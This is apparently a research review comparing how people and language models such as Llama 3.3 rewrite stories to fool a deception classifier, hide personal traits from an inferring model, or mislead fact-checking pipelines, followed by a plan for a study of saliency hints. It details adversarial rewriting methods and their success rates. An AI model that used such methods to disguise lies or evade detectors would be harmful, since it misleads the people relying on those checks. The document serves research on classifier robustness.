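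Pfründer and colleagues had expected people to need fewer attempts than Llama, as they had in the film-review experiment. Instead, people reached their best result after 4.5 attempts on average and Llama after 3.0. The averages were 4.2 and 2.4 for lies, and 4.7 and 3.9 for truths, though the difference for truths could be due to chance.

The figure for truths is a poor measure of Llama's efficiency, because nearly all of its attacks on truths failed and ran to the tenth attempt. If feedback had made no difference, the best of ten attempts would have come at position 5.5 on average. Llama's best attempts came earlier than that, which suggests that its later attempts at truths were, if anything, worse than its first ones. In successful human attacks, by contrast, the classifier's confidence fell gradually from one attempt to the next.

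### Why the accuracy is similar but the AUC is not

The classifier had labelled every story correctly before it was attacked, so its accuracy after the attacks is the share of attacks that failed. That accuracy was 0.48 for people and 0.46 for Llama. Pfründer and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.59 after human attacks and 0.77 after Llama's.

The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks texts, regardless of where it draws the line between the labels. Take one truthful and one deceptive story at random, and let *s* be the classifier's score for "truthful". Then

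AUC = P(*s* of the truthful story > *s* of the deceptive story)

with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

In an invented example, three truthful stories score 90%, 85% and 70%, and three deceptive ones score 75%, 60% and 55%. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier labels all six truthful, so its accuracy is 50%. But the truthful story scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one truthful and one deceptive story, so the AUC is 0.89. Raising the cut-off to 80% would label five of the six stories correctly.

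Llama's attacks similarly raised the scores of the lies and barely changed those of the truths, so the classifier labelled 258 of the 278 rewrites truthful. The published success rates imply that both stories were labelled truthful in 87% of pairs, and the AUC implies that the truthful story still scored higher in about 78% of those pairs. Many of the lies ended with scores not far above 50%, because the attack stopped as soon as the label changed.

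People's rewrites lowered the scores of truths as well as raising the scores of lies, which damages the ranking more than changing only one of them. In about 27% of pairs, the classifier labelled the truth deceptive and the lie truthful, so the lie necessarily had the higher score. This happened in only 4% of Llama's pairs.

Pfründer and colleagues compare these results with an AUC of 0.86 before the attacks, but that figure covers all 505 test stories. For the stories that people and Llama attacked, the AUC must have been 1, since every truth scored at least 80% and every lie at most 20%. Both kinds of attack therefore lowered the AUC by more than the comparison suggests.

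Llama's attacks can still do harm despite the higher AUC. A stricter cut-off would catch more of the rewritten lies, but it would also reject more ordinary truthful stories, and the classifier already mislabels about a quarter of those.

### What people and Llama changed

One made-up story in the experiment describes a breakfast with a niece "who I adore" and "the most delicious and tasty waffles known to man". The classifier labelled it deceptive with 84% confidence. On the first attempt, a participant toned it down by calling the niece one "that i am really fond of" and removing the superlatives about the waffles. The classifier labelled this version truthful with 78% confidence. Llama's first attempt had the pair "savoring the treat" and ended with the wish to "create lasting memories". The classifier still labelled it deceptive, but with only 50.4% confidence. The example is not typical,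 since Llama usually did better than people at rewriting made-up stories, but it shows the difference in style.

To compare the changes, Pfründer and colleagues measured 30 features of each text, most of them from theories of lying. According to one of these theories, Reality Monitoring, memories of real events contain more sensory detail, feelings, places and times than invented ones, and fewer traces of reasoning. The Reality Monitoring score is the sum of the percentages of words about sensory detail, feelings, places and times, minus the percentage of words about thinking. The table shows the average change from the original.

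| | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words about thinking (percentage points) | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.0 | +2.0 | +7.1 | +9.0 |
| Number of sentences | −3.6 | −0.8 | −4.9 | −3.6 |

People moved the first two features in opposite directions depending on the goal, as the theory would predict, while Llama moved them in the same direction for every goal. Llama also made its texts wordier and harder to read.

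Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of what lies sound like, even if they cannot explain it. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The interaction between attacker and goal accounts for only 2% to 3% of the variation in these two features, far too little to explain the gap in success. People also had feedback after every attempt, and the analysis uses one rewrite per attack, apparently the most successful, so that rewrite's features partly reflect what this classifier responds to. First attempts would be better evidence of what people already believed, because people wrote them before seeing any feedback on their own changes.

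Participants' accounts of their methods fit the idea that targeted changes work better than general ones. Of the 49 people whose main strategy was to change details, 36 succeeded, compared with 34 of the 82 who simply rephrased. One participant removed the food from a story and made it vaguer. Another tried to sound callous and wrote that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of "passed away".

Llama's style also makes its rewrites easy to recognise. A simple program using the 30 features correctly told rewrites from originals in all 114 test texts, while two such programs were right about human rewrites only 70% and 77% of the time. A defender could look for this style, but the test covers one model with one prompt, and honest people also use language models to polish their writing.

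### What plain paraphrasing does to the label

Llama's rewrites might have fooled the classifier even without instructions to do so, if the classifier rates any text in Llama's usual style as truthful. To test this, Pfründer and colleagues had Llama paraphrase the same stories once each, with the same rules about meaning, grammar and length but no mention of lies or a classifier. They compared these paraphrases with Llama's first attempts in the main experiment.

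| | Lies labelled truthful (%) | Truths labelled deceptive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Told only to paraphrase | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| Told to fool the classifier, first attempt | 53.8 | 0.0 |

The instruction to fool the classifier raised Llama's success rate with lies by 18.4 percentage points, so that success did not come from rewriting alone. But Llama reached about two-thirds of its first-attempt success rate without that instruction, so someone who only asks a language model to tidy up an invented story may get it past this classifier by accident.

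The control also provides evidence against regression to the mean as the main cause. Because the researchers chose stories with extreme scores, almost any change might make the scores less extreme. If this were the main cause, plain paraphrasing should have lowered the classifier's confidence for both kinds of story. Paraphrasing lowered confidence by 32 points for lies but by only 1 point for truths, so Llama's style is a more likely cause.

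Llama's first attempts to make truths look deceptive lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.9 points, about as much as the control, plain paraphrasing, did. Pfründer and colleagues take the improvement with lies as a sign that Llama was actually carrying out the task, but that improvement doesn't show that it did so with truths.

Llama had one attempt to paraphrase each lie and ten to attack, so the 35.4% for paraphrasing is not comparable with the final 90.6% for attacks. A control with ten plain paraphrases of each lie would have been useful, since these might have flipped many more labels. A control in which people paraphrased without a target would also have helped, because it is unclear how much of their success came from trying to deceive the classifier.

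### Exclusions on both sides

Pfründer and colleagues left 70 human attacks out of the success rates because the meaning had changed, and 52 of Llama's because at least one attempt was too short. Counting these as failures gives 117 successes in 293 human attacks (40%) and 150 in 330 Llama attacks (45%). These percentages were calculated for this report, and the difference could be due to chance.

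This probably underrates Llama. The web page rejected human attempts of the wrong length, so people could correct them, whereas Llama had only an instruction about the lower limit. A single attempt that was too short ruled out the whole attack, even if another attempt of the right length had flipped the label. If the 52 attacks would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, Llama's rate would stay at 54%, clearly above people's 40%.

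Human rewrites averaged 3.15 for how well they followed from the summary, compared with 3.56 for the originals and 3.66 for Llama's rewrites. The researchers used an unusual exclusion rule, removing the lowest-rated human rewrites one by one until the Bayes factor for human rewrites scoring below the originals was under 10. Just below that level, the data are still almost ten times as likely if there is a real difference as if there is none, so the remaining human rewrites may still have been less faithful on average.

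Pfründer and colleagues also applied the rule to each group as a whole instead of to each text. The 70 rewrites they excluded probably scored below about 2.7. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 18 of Llama's rewrites also scored that low, but the researchers kept them because Llama's average was high.

Raters checked each rewrite against the short summary, not the original, so they could miss changes to details the summary left out, and a polished text might seem more realistic regardless of what it changed. The check also didn't cover grammar or naturalness. The participant who toned down the waffles, for example, wrote a lower-case "i" and ran several sentences together. If careless writing makes a story look more spontaneous to the classifier, some people may have gained an advantage by breaking the rules that Llama followed.

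### Why Llama failed with truths

Pfründer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train language models to be helpful and honest, so the models may lack a good representation of how lies are worded. The second is based on truth-default theory, according to which people believe a statement unless something in it makes them suspicious. A classifier might similarly label a text truthful once a rewrite has removed the signs of lying. Making a truth look false would then be harder, because the attacker has to add such signs.

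The results for people count against the second explanation. If this classifier were generally easier to push towards "truthful", people should also have found that direction easier, but their success rates were practically identical in both directions. The classifier's results on other datasets also don't suggest that it generally defaults to "truthful". It labelled about 93% of 2,500 sincere and insincere opinions deceptive. It seems more likely that the classifier learned to associate certain styles with each label, and that Llama's style happens to resemble those it associates with "truthful".

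The same observation offers a simpler alternative to the first explanation. Llama may be able to describe or even imitate a liar's wording, but its sentences are also polished, and this classifier treats polish as a sign of truth. The polish helps Llama make lies look true but makes it harder to make truths look like lies. Testing the same rewrites on a classifier that relies on different cues would help to separate the two explanations, since if Llama doesn't understand deception, it should do poorly there too.

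It is also uncertain how well the human results generalize, because people were tested against only one classifier. That classifier was right only 51% to 59% of the time on four other datasets, which included fake hotel reviews and statements from real trials. It learned to tell remembered stories from imagined ones in Hippocorpus, so people who fool it have not necessarily written a lie that would be convincing, or a truth that would seem suspicious, in any other setting.

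The results also depend on which model rewrites the statements. Pfründer and colleagues tried two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, before choosing Llama as the most effective overall. All three had trouble with truths, but Qwen had less than the others. It lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 17 points for truths and 35 for lies, compared with 10 and 60 for Llama. The main result therefore comes from a model with an especially large gap between truths and lies.

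The models were given no examples of deceptive stories and did not use a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Giving a model five invented stories from Hippocorpus might help it imitate wording that this classifier labels as deceptive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did something similar in a test of programs that detect AI-written text, giving language models five passages by an author to imitate.

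### Tailoring an attack to its judge

Pfründer and colleagues gave the attacker feedback but no description of how the classifier works. The earlier study *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* also used stories from Hippocorpus, but gave the attacker a description and no feedback. A language model rewrote each invented story once to make it look true to a particular judge.

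The first judge was a group of people who rated how detailed each story was, because earlier research had found that this reveals lies better than asking directly whether a story is true. The second was a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. For the human judges, the researchers told GPT-4o that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the classifier, they gave GPT-4o the ten most important words and phrases, including "ago", "year" and "recent", and the classifier's score for the story.

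In the table, *d* is the gap between people's average ratings of truths and lies, divided by the spread of the ratings. A *d* of zero means that people rated truths and lies the same on average.

| Invented stories | People's ratings (*d*) | Classifier's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 64 |
| Rewritten for people | −0.04 | 63 |
| Rewritten for the classifier | 0.36 | 51 |

One version of the rewritten statements was meant to fool the classifier and the other to fool human readers. Each version reduced its intended target's accuracy to chance but hardly affected the other target's accuracy. An attack that fools a classifier may therefore make lies no harder for people to spot.

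However, both judges were weak to begin with. The classifier labelled only 64% of the originals correctly, and an attacker who knows which words it counts can add them. In the study's first experiment, GPT-4-turbo rewrote stories to convince human readers. A stronger classifier based on a language model still labelled 71% to 77% of stories correctly, down from 78%, but nobody tested it with an attack tailored to that classifier.

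The study predicted that making truthful statements look deceptive would be harder than making deceptive ones look truthful, whether the judge was a person or a machine, and called for a comparison with human attackers. Pfründer and colleagues' results support the prediction for attacks by language models but not for attacks by people.

*Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024) compared people with a language model, using only human judges. Both wrote about relationships, with or without instructions to sound human, and other people guessed whether a person or the model had written each text. The instructions helped only the model, presumably because the people already sounded human and had less to gain.

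### Hiding personal traits from a language model

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, had people write against a general-purpose language model that guesses personal traits from a text, whereas the target in the studies of deception was a small classifier or a human reader. They showed 240 US adults short online comments that each revealed one trait, such as the writer's age, job or home town. Participants learned which trait the model could infer and rewrote the comment to hide it while keeping the meaning. Each person rewrote four comments, with one attempt per comment and no feedback.

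The researchers gave ChatGPT the same task with a simple prompt. They also tested Rescriber, a tool that finds explicit personal information and either replaces it with a placeholder or makes it less specific.

| | Trait hidden (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0 |
| People | 27.6 |
| Rescriber, placeholder | 24.0 |
| Rescriber, less specific | 12.0 |

The study used only 32 different comments, so ChatGPT's 50% appears to mean 16 successes. Its true rate could plausibly be between about a third and two-thirds. Rescriber's percentages cover only the comments in which it found something to remove.

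To hide a personal detail from the model, a writer has to find every clue to it. One comment about a ghost mentioned the Munich Residenz, an executed monarch and ornate halls. ChatGPT only replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", and the model still inferred Munich. A participant also changed the monarch to a man and left out the ornate halls, which hid the city. In another comment, a taxi driver said that people "respected me driving them around more" after the driver turned 30. A participant's version mentioned giving people rides, which still revealed the job, while ChatGPT removed the driving altogether.

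The researchers sorted 124 human rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common, but only 37% of the rewrites that used it hid the trait, compared with 67% of those that made a detail more general and 71% of those that added ambiguity. These figures overstate success in the study as a whole, because the researchers aimed for a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. Adjusting for the overall success rate of 27.6% gives roughly 18% for paraphrasing, 43% for generalising and 49% for ambiguity. As in the deception experiment, changing something specific worked better than rewording.

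Wang and colleagues used only an automatic similarity score, without human raters, to check whether rewrites kept their meaning. People's rewrites scored lower than those of either tool. One participant rewrote a comment about hidden spots downtown that were already all over Instagram as "People on social media know a lot of places". This counts as a success because it hid the writer's age, but it kept little of the comment. If a success must also keep the meaning, the success rate is probably below 28% for people and may be somewhat below 50% for ChatGPT.

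Hiding a trait also differs from getting a wrong label because the rewrite has to remove some information from the original comment, so keeping its full meaning would sometimes make success impossible. The participants rewrote synthetic comments that revealed nothing about them, and they might have tried harder with their own.

### Newer targets and edited drafts

Language models can also attack more elaborate systems when they get better instructions. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. One language model rewrote the claim, and a second revised the first model's instructions after each failure. With ten attempts and only a true-or-false verdict as feedback, they fooled systems based on modern language models 20% to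 40% of the time. Revising the instructions raised the success rate against the hardest target by about 10 percentage points. The study had no human attackers. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, Llama was given its earlier results but kept the same instructions throughout, so that experiment may underestimate what a language model can do.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of people with one of the year's leading models on the same rewriting task. The 4% success rate with truths is therefore best read as a result for Llama 3.3 with a plain prompt.

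In practice, many people would probably ask a model for a draft and then edit it. The closest evidence comes from studies with other goals. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, to match their own style. Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing and lowered their scores on an AI-text detector. Participants felt that the edited texts represented them well, but by an automatic measure of style, the texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own.

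If the same happens in an attack, a person who edits Llama's version of a lie would keep much of the style that makes it look true. To make a true statement look false, a person editing Llama's version would first have to remove that style, and might do better to start from the original.

Knowing about a detector may also change how people use a model. Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that a program would scan the result for AI-written text. Judges then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one they thought was human-written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The judges made 1,999 choices, but with so few writers, the small difference may reflect who happened to be in each group.

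Editing drafts by hand can be expensive. For *Triospect* (2026), a study of how well detectors work on edited AI text, five annotators each revised 50 texts and changed more than half of the content. This cost about $2,000, or $8 per text. None of these three studies tested how well people can flip a classifier's label while keeping a text's meaning, so we can't tell from them whether a person working from a model's draft would do better than a person or a model alone.

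## Planning a study that isolates the effect of help

Bartolo and colleagues could credit their writers' gains to suggestions because they randomly assigned some people to work without them. The same approach would work for saliency and candidate words. Film reviews are a harmless subject for such a study. Each writer gets short reviews that a classifier labels correctly, and edits each one until the label changes. Readers must still recognise the original sentiment in the edited version.

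### Choosing the arms

An arm is a group of writers who all work under the same conditions. Any two arms that the researchers want to compare should differ in only one condition.

| Arm | What the writer gets | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Label and confidence for each version | – | – |
| Saliency | The same, plus words coloured by influence | Label only | Total effect of the colours |
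| Random highlights | The same, but with the colours shuffled | Saliency | Whether it matters which words have colours |
| Candidate words | Label, confidence and menus of replacements | Label only | Effect of suggested vocabulary |
| Both | Colours and menus | Saliency, candidate words | What each kind of help adds to the other |
| Edited automated output | A program's version to start from, then label and confidence | Label only | Value of the program's draft |
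| Automated output | No writer | Edited automated output | Value of the person |
| Plain rewrite | Instructions to reword the review, with no mention of a classifier | First versions in "label only" | Effect of trying to fool the classifier |

The candidate-words arm should have a menu on every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, with the options in random order and without scores. Sorting the options by score, or limiting menus to the most influential words, would reveal saliency.

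The page should show the classifier's response only when the writer presses a button. Writers in each arm then produce their first version before getting any feedback on their own changes, so it can be compared with a plain rewrite. This comparison matters because rewording a text can change its label by accident. When Pfründer and colleagues had Llama simply paraphrase the lies, the label changed for 35.4% of them.

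A team that cannot run every arm could start with three: label only, saliency, and random highlights. Mozes and colleagues gave all their writers saliency colours, so their experiment lacks the label-only and random-highlights arms.

### What random highlights add

The closest existing test of saliency is by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They randomly assigned 173 crowdworkers to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier would switch its label between genuine and fake. Each person alternated between reviews with highlights (20 in total) and reviews without them (10 in total). The table shows how often people changed a BERT classifier's label.

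| Highlights | While visible (%) | On reviews without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus a list of 40 telltale words | 40.6 | 31.6 |

LIME and integrated gradients are two standard ways of estimating a word's influence. Only integrated gradients helped, but people followed LIME's highlights more closely. With LIME, 67% of their first word replacements were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 51% with integrated gradients. A log of writers editing highlighted words is therefore not evidence that the highlights help.

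The experiment did not test random highlights, so part of the benefit of integrated gradients could come from having any highlights. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found such an effect among people who judged similar hotel reviews and could see a program's verdict. People followed the verdict 78.7% of the time when ten influential words were highlighted. With ten random words highlighted, they followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than with no highlights.

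Expecting help may also change how people work. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 2023) told 64 people that an AI was adapting a letter-recognition task to them. There was no AI, but people expected to do better with it and did slightly better. In a similar test with a computer mouse, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 2026) raised the expectations of 28 people without changing their performance. The evidence is mixed, but a random-highlight arm controls for any such effect, because its writers also believe they have help. The researchers should ask all the writers beforehand how well they expect to do, to check that expectations match in the two arms.

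Random highlights can also make people do worse, so the study still needs the label-only arm. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), people judged whether product reviews were about books, and they were less accurate when only a third of the reviews had useful highlights than when none had any. If the saliency arm does better than the random-highlight arm but not the label-only arm, the most likely explanation is that the random highlights misled people.

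To make the random version, the program can shuffle the saliency scores among the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the same review. This keeps the number and strength of the colours the same, and avoids the suspicious look of coloured words like "of". Some opinion words will get strong colours by chance, so the test is slightly conservative.

If saliency highlights make no difference, they may have been poor. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted a simulated program's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. They did worse when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when the highlights were fully correct, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should check that removing the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence much more than removing other words.

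### Choosing the reviews

A suitable collection would be 150 reviews of about 50 words, half of them positive, divided into ten sets of 15. Readers are less likely to miss a reversed phrase in a short review. Each writer gets one set, and every arm uses all ten sets equally often so that no arm gets easier reviews than another. Three people should confirm the sentiment of each review before the study starts, since readers sometimes disagree about unaltered reviews too.

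The classifier's starting confidence should also be similar across reviews. At 55%, almost any edit can change the label, and at 99.9% perhaps none will. Help makes little difference in either case, so such reviews add noise that hides real effects. Pfründer and colleagues used texts with a confidence of 80% to 100%. A narrower range, such as 85% to 95%, would make the reviews more similar, but the results would apply only to reviews in that range. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme after any change, but this affects all arms equally, and the plain-rewrite arm measures the size of the effect.

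### One arm or all of them for each person

If each writer works under every condition, differences in skill cancel out and the study needs far fewer people. But writers remember what they learned from the help. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen the imitation model's highlights and word list changed 31.6% of labels on reviews without that help, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had it. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve this, because people learn less about the classifier from unaided work than from aided work. Writers who did the saliency task first would use what they learned in the label-only task, and the benefit of saliency would look too small.

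Assigning each person to one arm is therefore safer. Everyone first edits the same three practice reviews, seeing only the classifier's label and confidence, and the computer then assigns each person to an arm. Ramírez and colleagues' server kept the groups even by choosing at random among the arms with the fewest people so far.

Practice and fatigue still affect results within an arm. Ramírez and colleagues found that only people with highlights made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, so a study with only three reviews per person might miss a benefit that appears later. Each writer should get the 15 reviews in a different random order, with a break halfway, and the researchers should compare early reviews with late ones.

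If there are too few participants for separate arms, each condition should come first equally often, and participants should see different reviews in each condition. Researchers can then separately report the results from everyone's first condition, which are free of carry-over. You and Lowd planned to start everyone with the automated and manual conditions, which would rule out that check.

### Equal limits on time and queries

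Every writer gets five minutes per review, including the time spent reading menus. Arora and colleagues allowed three minutes, and people made an average of 7.5 edits per review.

The query limit has to include the queries that produce the hints. For a 50-word review, colouring the words by deletion takes 51 queries, one for the original and one for each deleted word. With a limit of 120 queries per review, a writer in the saliency arm has 69 left for checking new versions. If the page recalculated the colours after every change, the same limit would allow only one recalculation. The colours should therefore stay fixed unless the writer chooses to use some of the remaining queries to update them.

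The random-highlight arm uses the same 51 queries, because the program must calculate the saliency scores before it can shuffle them. Menus without scores require no queries, while sorting 20 candidates for each of five words would require 100.

Few people will use 69 checks in five minutes, so the limit mainly restricts the automated attack. TextFooler needed more than 120 queries on average even for sentences of about 20 words. The study should therefore report the program's results both with the limit and with its usual settings.

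### How many people to recruit

Suppose the label-only arm succeeds with 50% of reviews and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. They choose a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect a true difference of that size. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent attempts needed in each arm is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

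Here that is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388.

Attempts by the same person are not independent, because a good writer succeeds more often on all of them. The within-person correlation ρ measures this, with 0 meaning that one person's results are no more alike than those of different people. If each person edits *m* reviews, the number of attempts has to grow by a factor of

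1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 15 reviews per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. The study then needs about 930 attempts, or 62 people, per arm.

| Reviews per person | Attempts per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 388 |
| 5 | 543 | 109 |
| 15 | 931 | 62 |
| 30 | 1,513 | 50 |

Asking each person for more than 15 reviews does little to reduce the number of people needed. Even with unlimited reviews per person, each arm would need about 39 people. The correlation is a guess until there is a pilot. If it were 0.2, each arm would need 98 people.

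If each person worked on 15 reviews in each condition, the study would need about 24 people instead of the 124 in the two arms. That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes no carry-over between conditions and the same benefit for everyone.

Smaller effects need much larger studies. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 250 people per arm. The difference between real and random highlights may well be that small, so researchers should base their sample size on that comparison if it is their main question. Arora and colleagues had about 25 people per arm and estimated the benefit of integrated gradients at 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 16.9.

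The significance level in the sample-size calculation should match the one in the analysis. Pfründer and colleagues planned for 5% but used 1% to guard against false positives. In the example, that stricter level would raise the number of people per arm from 62 to 92. A study that makes several comparisons usually needs a stricter level too.

Pilots often exaggerate effects. Pfründer and colleagues used estimates from a pilot of 386 attacks to simulate 1,000 experiments for each possible sample size, then repeated the simulation with the effect reduced to 75%, 50% and 25% of its estimated size. Small published studies are no more reliable as a guide. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that most used 100 items or fewer. The larger evaluations tended to report smaller effects, which can be a sign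 that small studies that find no effect go unpublished.

### Exclusions and invalid texts

Before collecting data, the researchers should register their rules for excluding people. Where possible, they should exclude people before assigning them to an arm, so that the arm cannot influence who is excluded. People who fail a comprehension check or skip the practice edits would not enter the study. After assignment, the researchers should exclude people only for technical failures.

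A study can lose a large share of its participants or texts. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) recruited 128 people for one study of altered images, and only 74 completed it without failing a check. Seventeen failed a test for colour blindness, although the recruitment platform had already screened out people who reported being colour-blind. A saliency display should therefore use lighter and darker shades of one colour. Pfründer and colleagues expected to exclude about 10% of attacks but excluded 24%, partly because they removed texts whose meaning had changed.

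Texts that lose their original sentiment should stay in the data as failures. Suppose participants in each of two arms attempt 100 reviews. In the first arm, the classifier's label changes for 60 reviews, but raters reject 30 of those for losing the original sentiment. In the second, the label changes for 45 and raters reject 10 of those. The second arm therefore has the higher valid success rate, 35% against 30%. Excluding the rejected texts would make the first arm seem better, with 30 successes out of 70 (43%) against 35 out of 90 (39%).

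Unfinished reviews also count as failures, because people may give up more often without help. In one of Ramírez and colleagues' tests, 41% of the people assigned to a version with highlights took on the task, but only 23% of those assigned to the version without. The people who took it on without highlights were probably more committed, so the groups were no longer comparable. A second analysis can leave out the reviews that nobody opened, to show how much the result depends on counting unfinished reviews as failures.

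### Keeping the unaided arm unaided

A writer who secretly pastes the review into a chatbot is no longer unaided, and writers in the arm without help are probably the most tempted to do this. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. It flagged 8% of participants on Prolific as using a language model, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where Mozes and colleagues had recruited their writers in 2021. Asking people not to use a language model is not enough. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used one after the researchers had asked them not to.

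In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who use crowdworkers, 32.3% reported disabling copy and paste. This only makes cheating less convenient, since people can retype a chatbot's answer. The most reliable solution is to supervise people in a room, as You and Lowd planned. Online, researchers can record keystroke timing and ask participants at the end whether they used a chatbot, promising that the answer won't affect their pay.

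### Pay, consent and data

Pfründer and colleagues paid £9 an hour, as did Fazlija and colleagues. At that rate, each writer would receive £13.50 for 75 minutes of editing and 15 minutes of instructions and practice. The three most important arms would cost about £2,500 for 186 writers, and all seven arms with writers would cost about £5,900 for 434. These totals exclude bonuses, raters and platform fees. People who fail the opening checks should still be paid for their time.

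Arora and colleagues paid 20 cents for every changed label and rejected edits that broke the rules. A bonus for each text that independent raters accept would be better, because it rewards writers for the outcome the study measures. The bonus should be the same in every arm.

An ethics board has to approve the study before recruitment begins. The consent form should explain that participants will try to change a program's answer, that the researchers will publish the edited texts, and that anyone can stop without losing the pay already earned. The researchers can show random highlights without lying if they tell people only that the highlights might help, as Ramírez and colleagues did, because that is true in both highlight arms. After the study, they should tell each person which arm they were in.

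Film reviews can describe violence or abuse, so someone should screen them first. The menus need screening too, because You and Lowd found that PWWS sometimes suggests nonsensical and possibly offensive words. A study of hate speech or threats would also need a clear warning, short sessions, and a way to skip any text without losing pay, and raters would need the same protections.

Pfründer and colleagues published their data, materials and analysis code. For an editing study, the most useful data to share are full logs that record each version of the text, its confidence score, the time and the hints on the screen. Before publishing, researchers should remove worker IDs and any personal details that people typed. If the target is a filter in real use, they should also tell its operator about the weaknesses.

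### Rating and analysing the texts

Raters should not know which arm a text came from, or whether anyone edited it. They see edited and original reviews in a random mix, and never two versions of the same review. Only texts that changed the classifier's label need a sentiment rating for the main result, but including some failed attempts allows a fair comparison of naturalness. Three raters judge each text, and it is valid if at least two choose the original sentiment.

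The main analysis should allow for differences between people and between reviews. A suitable model is

log-odds of a valid success = baseline + arm + person + review

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model estimates each writer's skill and how easy each review is, and accounts for both when comparing the arms. Without the term for the writer, 15 successes by one talented writer would count as 15 independent pieces of evidence. Arora and colleagues' model had a term for the set of reviews but none for the writer. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), how people read highlights varied strongly from person to person but not detectably from sentence to sentence.

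Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researchers should convert the result into percentage points and give a 95% interval. They can also report the mean time per valid example in each arm.

A study may find no significant difference simply because it was too small, so a claim that assisted texts are "just as natural" needs a different test. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. The researchers first decide the largest difference that is too small to matter, such as 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, they can call the texts equivalent. An interval from −0.18 to −0.02 would pass this test even though the difference is statistically significant. An interval from −0.5 to 0.3 would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

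### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Help always comes last | Writers also improve from early to late reviews within each condition |
| Writers switch between conditions | Unaided success is higher among people who had help first |
| No random-highlight arm | Writers often edit coloured words, but nothing shows that the choice of words mattered |
| Reviews with low starting confidence | Plain rewriting changes many labels |
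| Uncounted hint queries | Assisted writers seem to need a few queries where programs need hundreds |
| Excluding invalid texts | The arm with the most rejected texts has the fewest attempts left |
| Uneven dropout | Arms of equal size at assignment have different sizes at the end |
| Secret chatbot use | Long passages appear at once, and unaided texts are unusually polished |
| Raters who know the source | The difference in ratings shrinks when new raters judge the same texts blind |
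| Treating attempts as independent | Intervals are narrow despite few writers, and removing one writer changes the conclusion |
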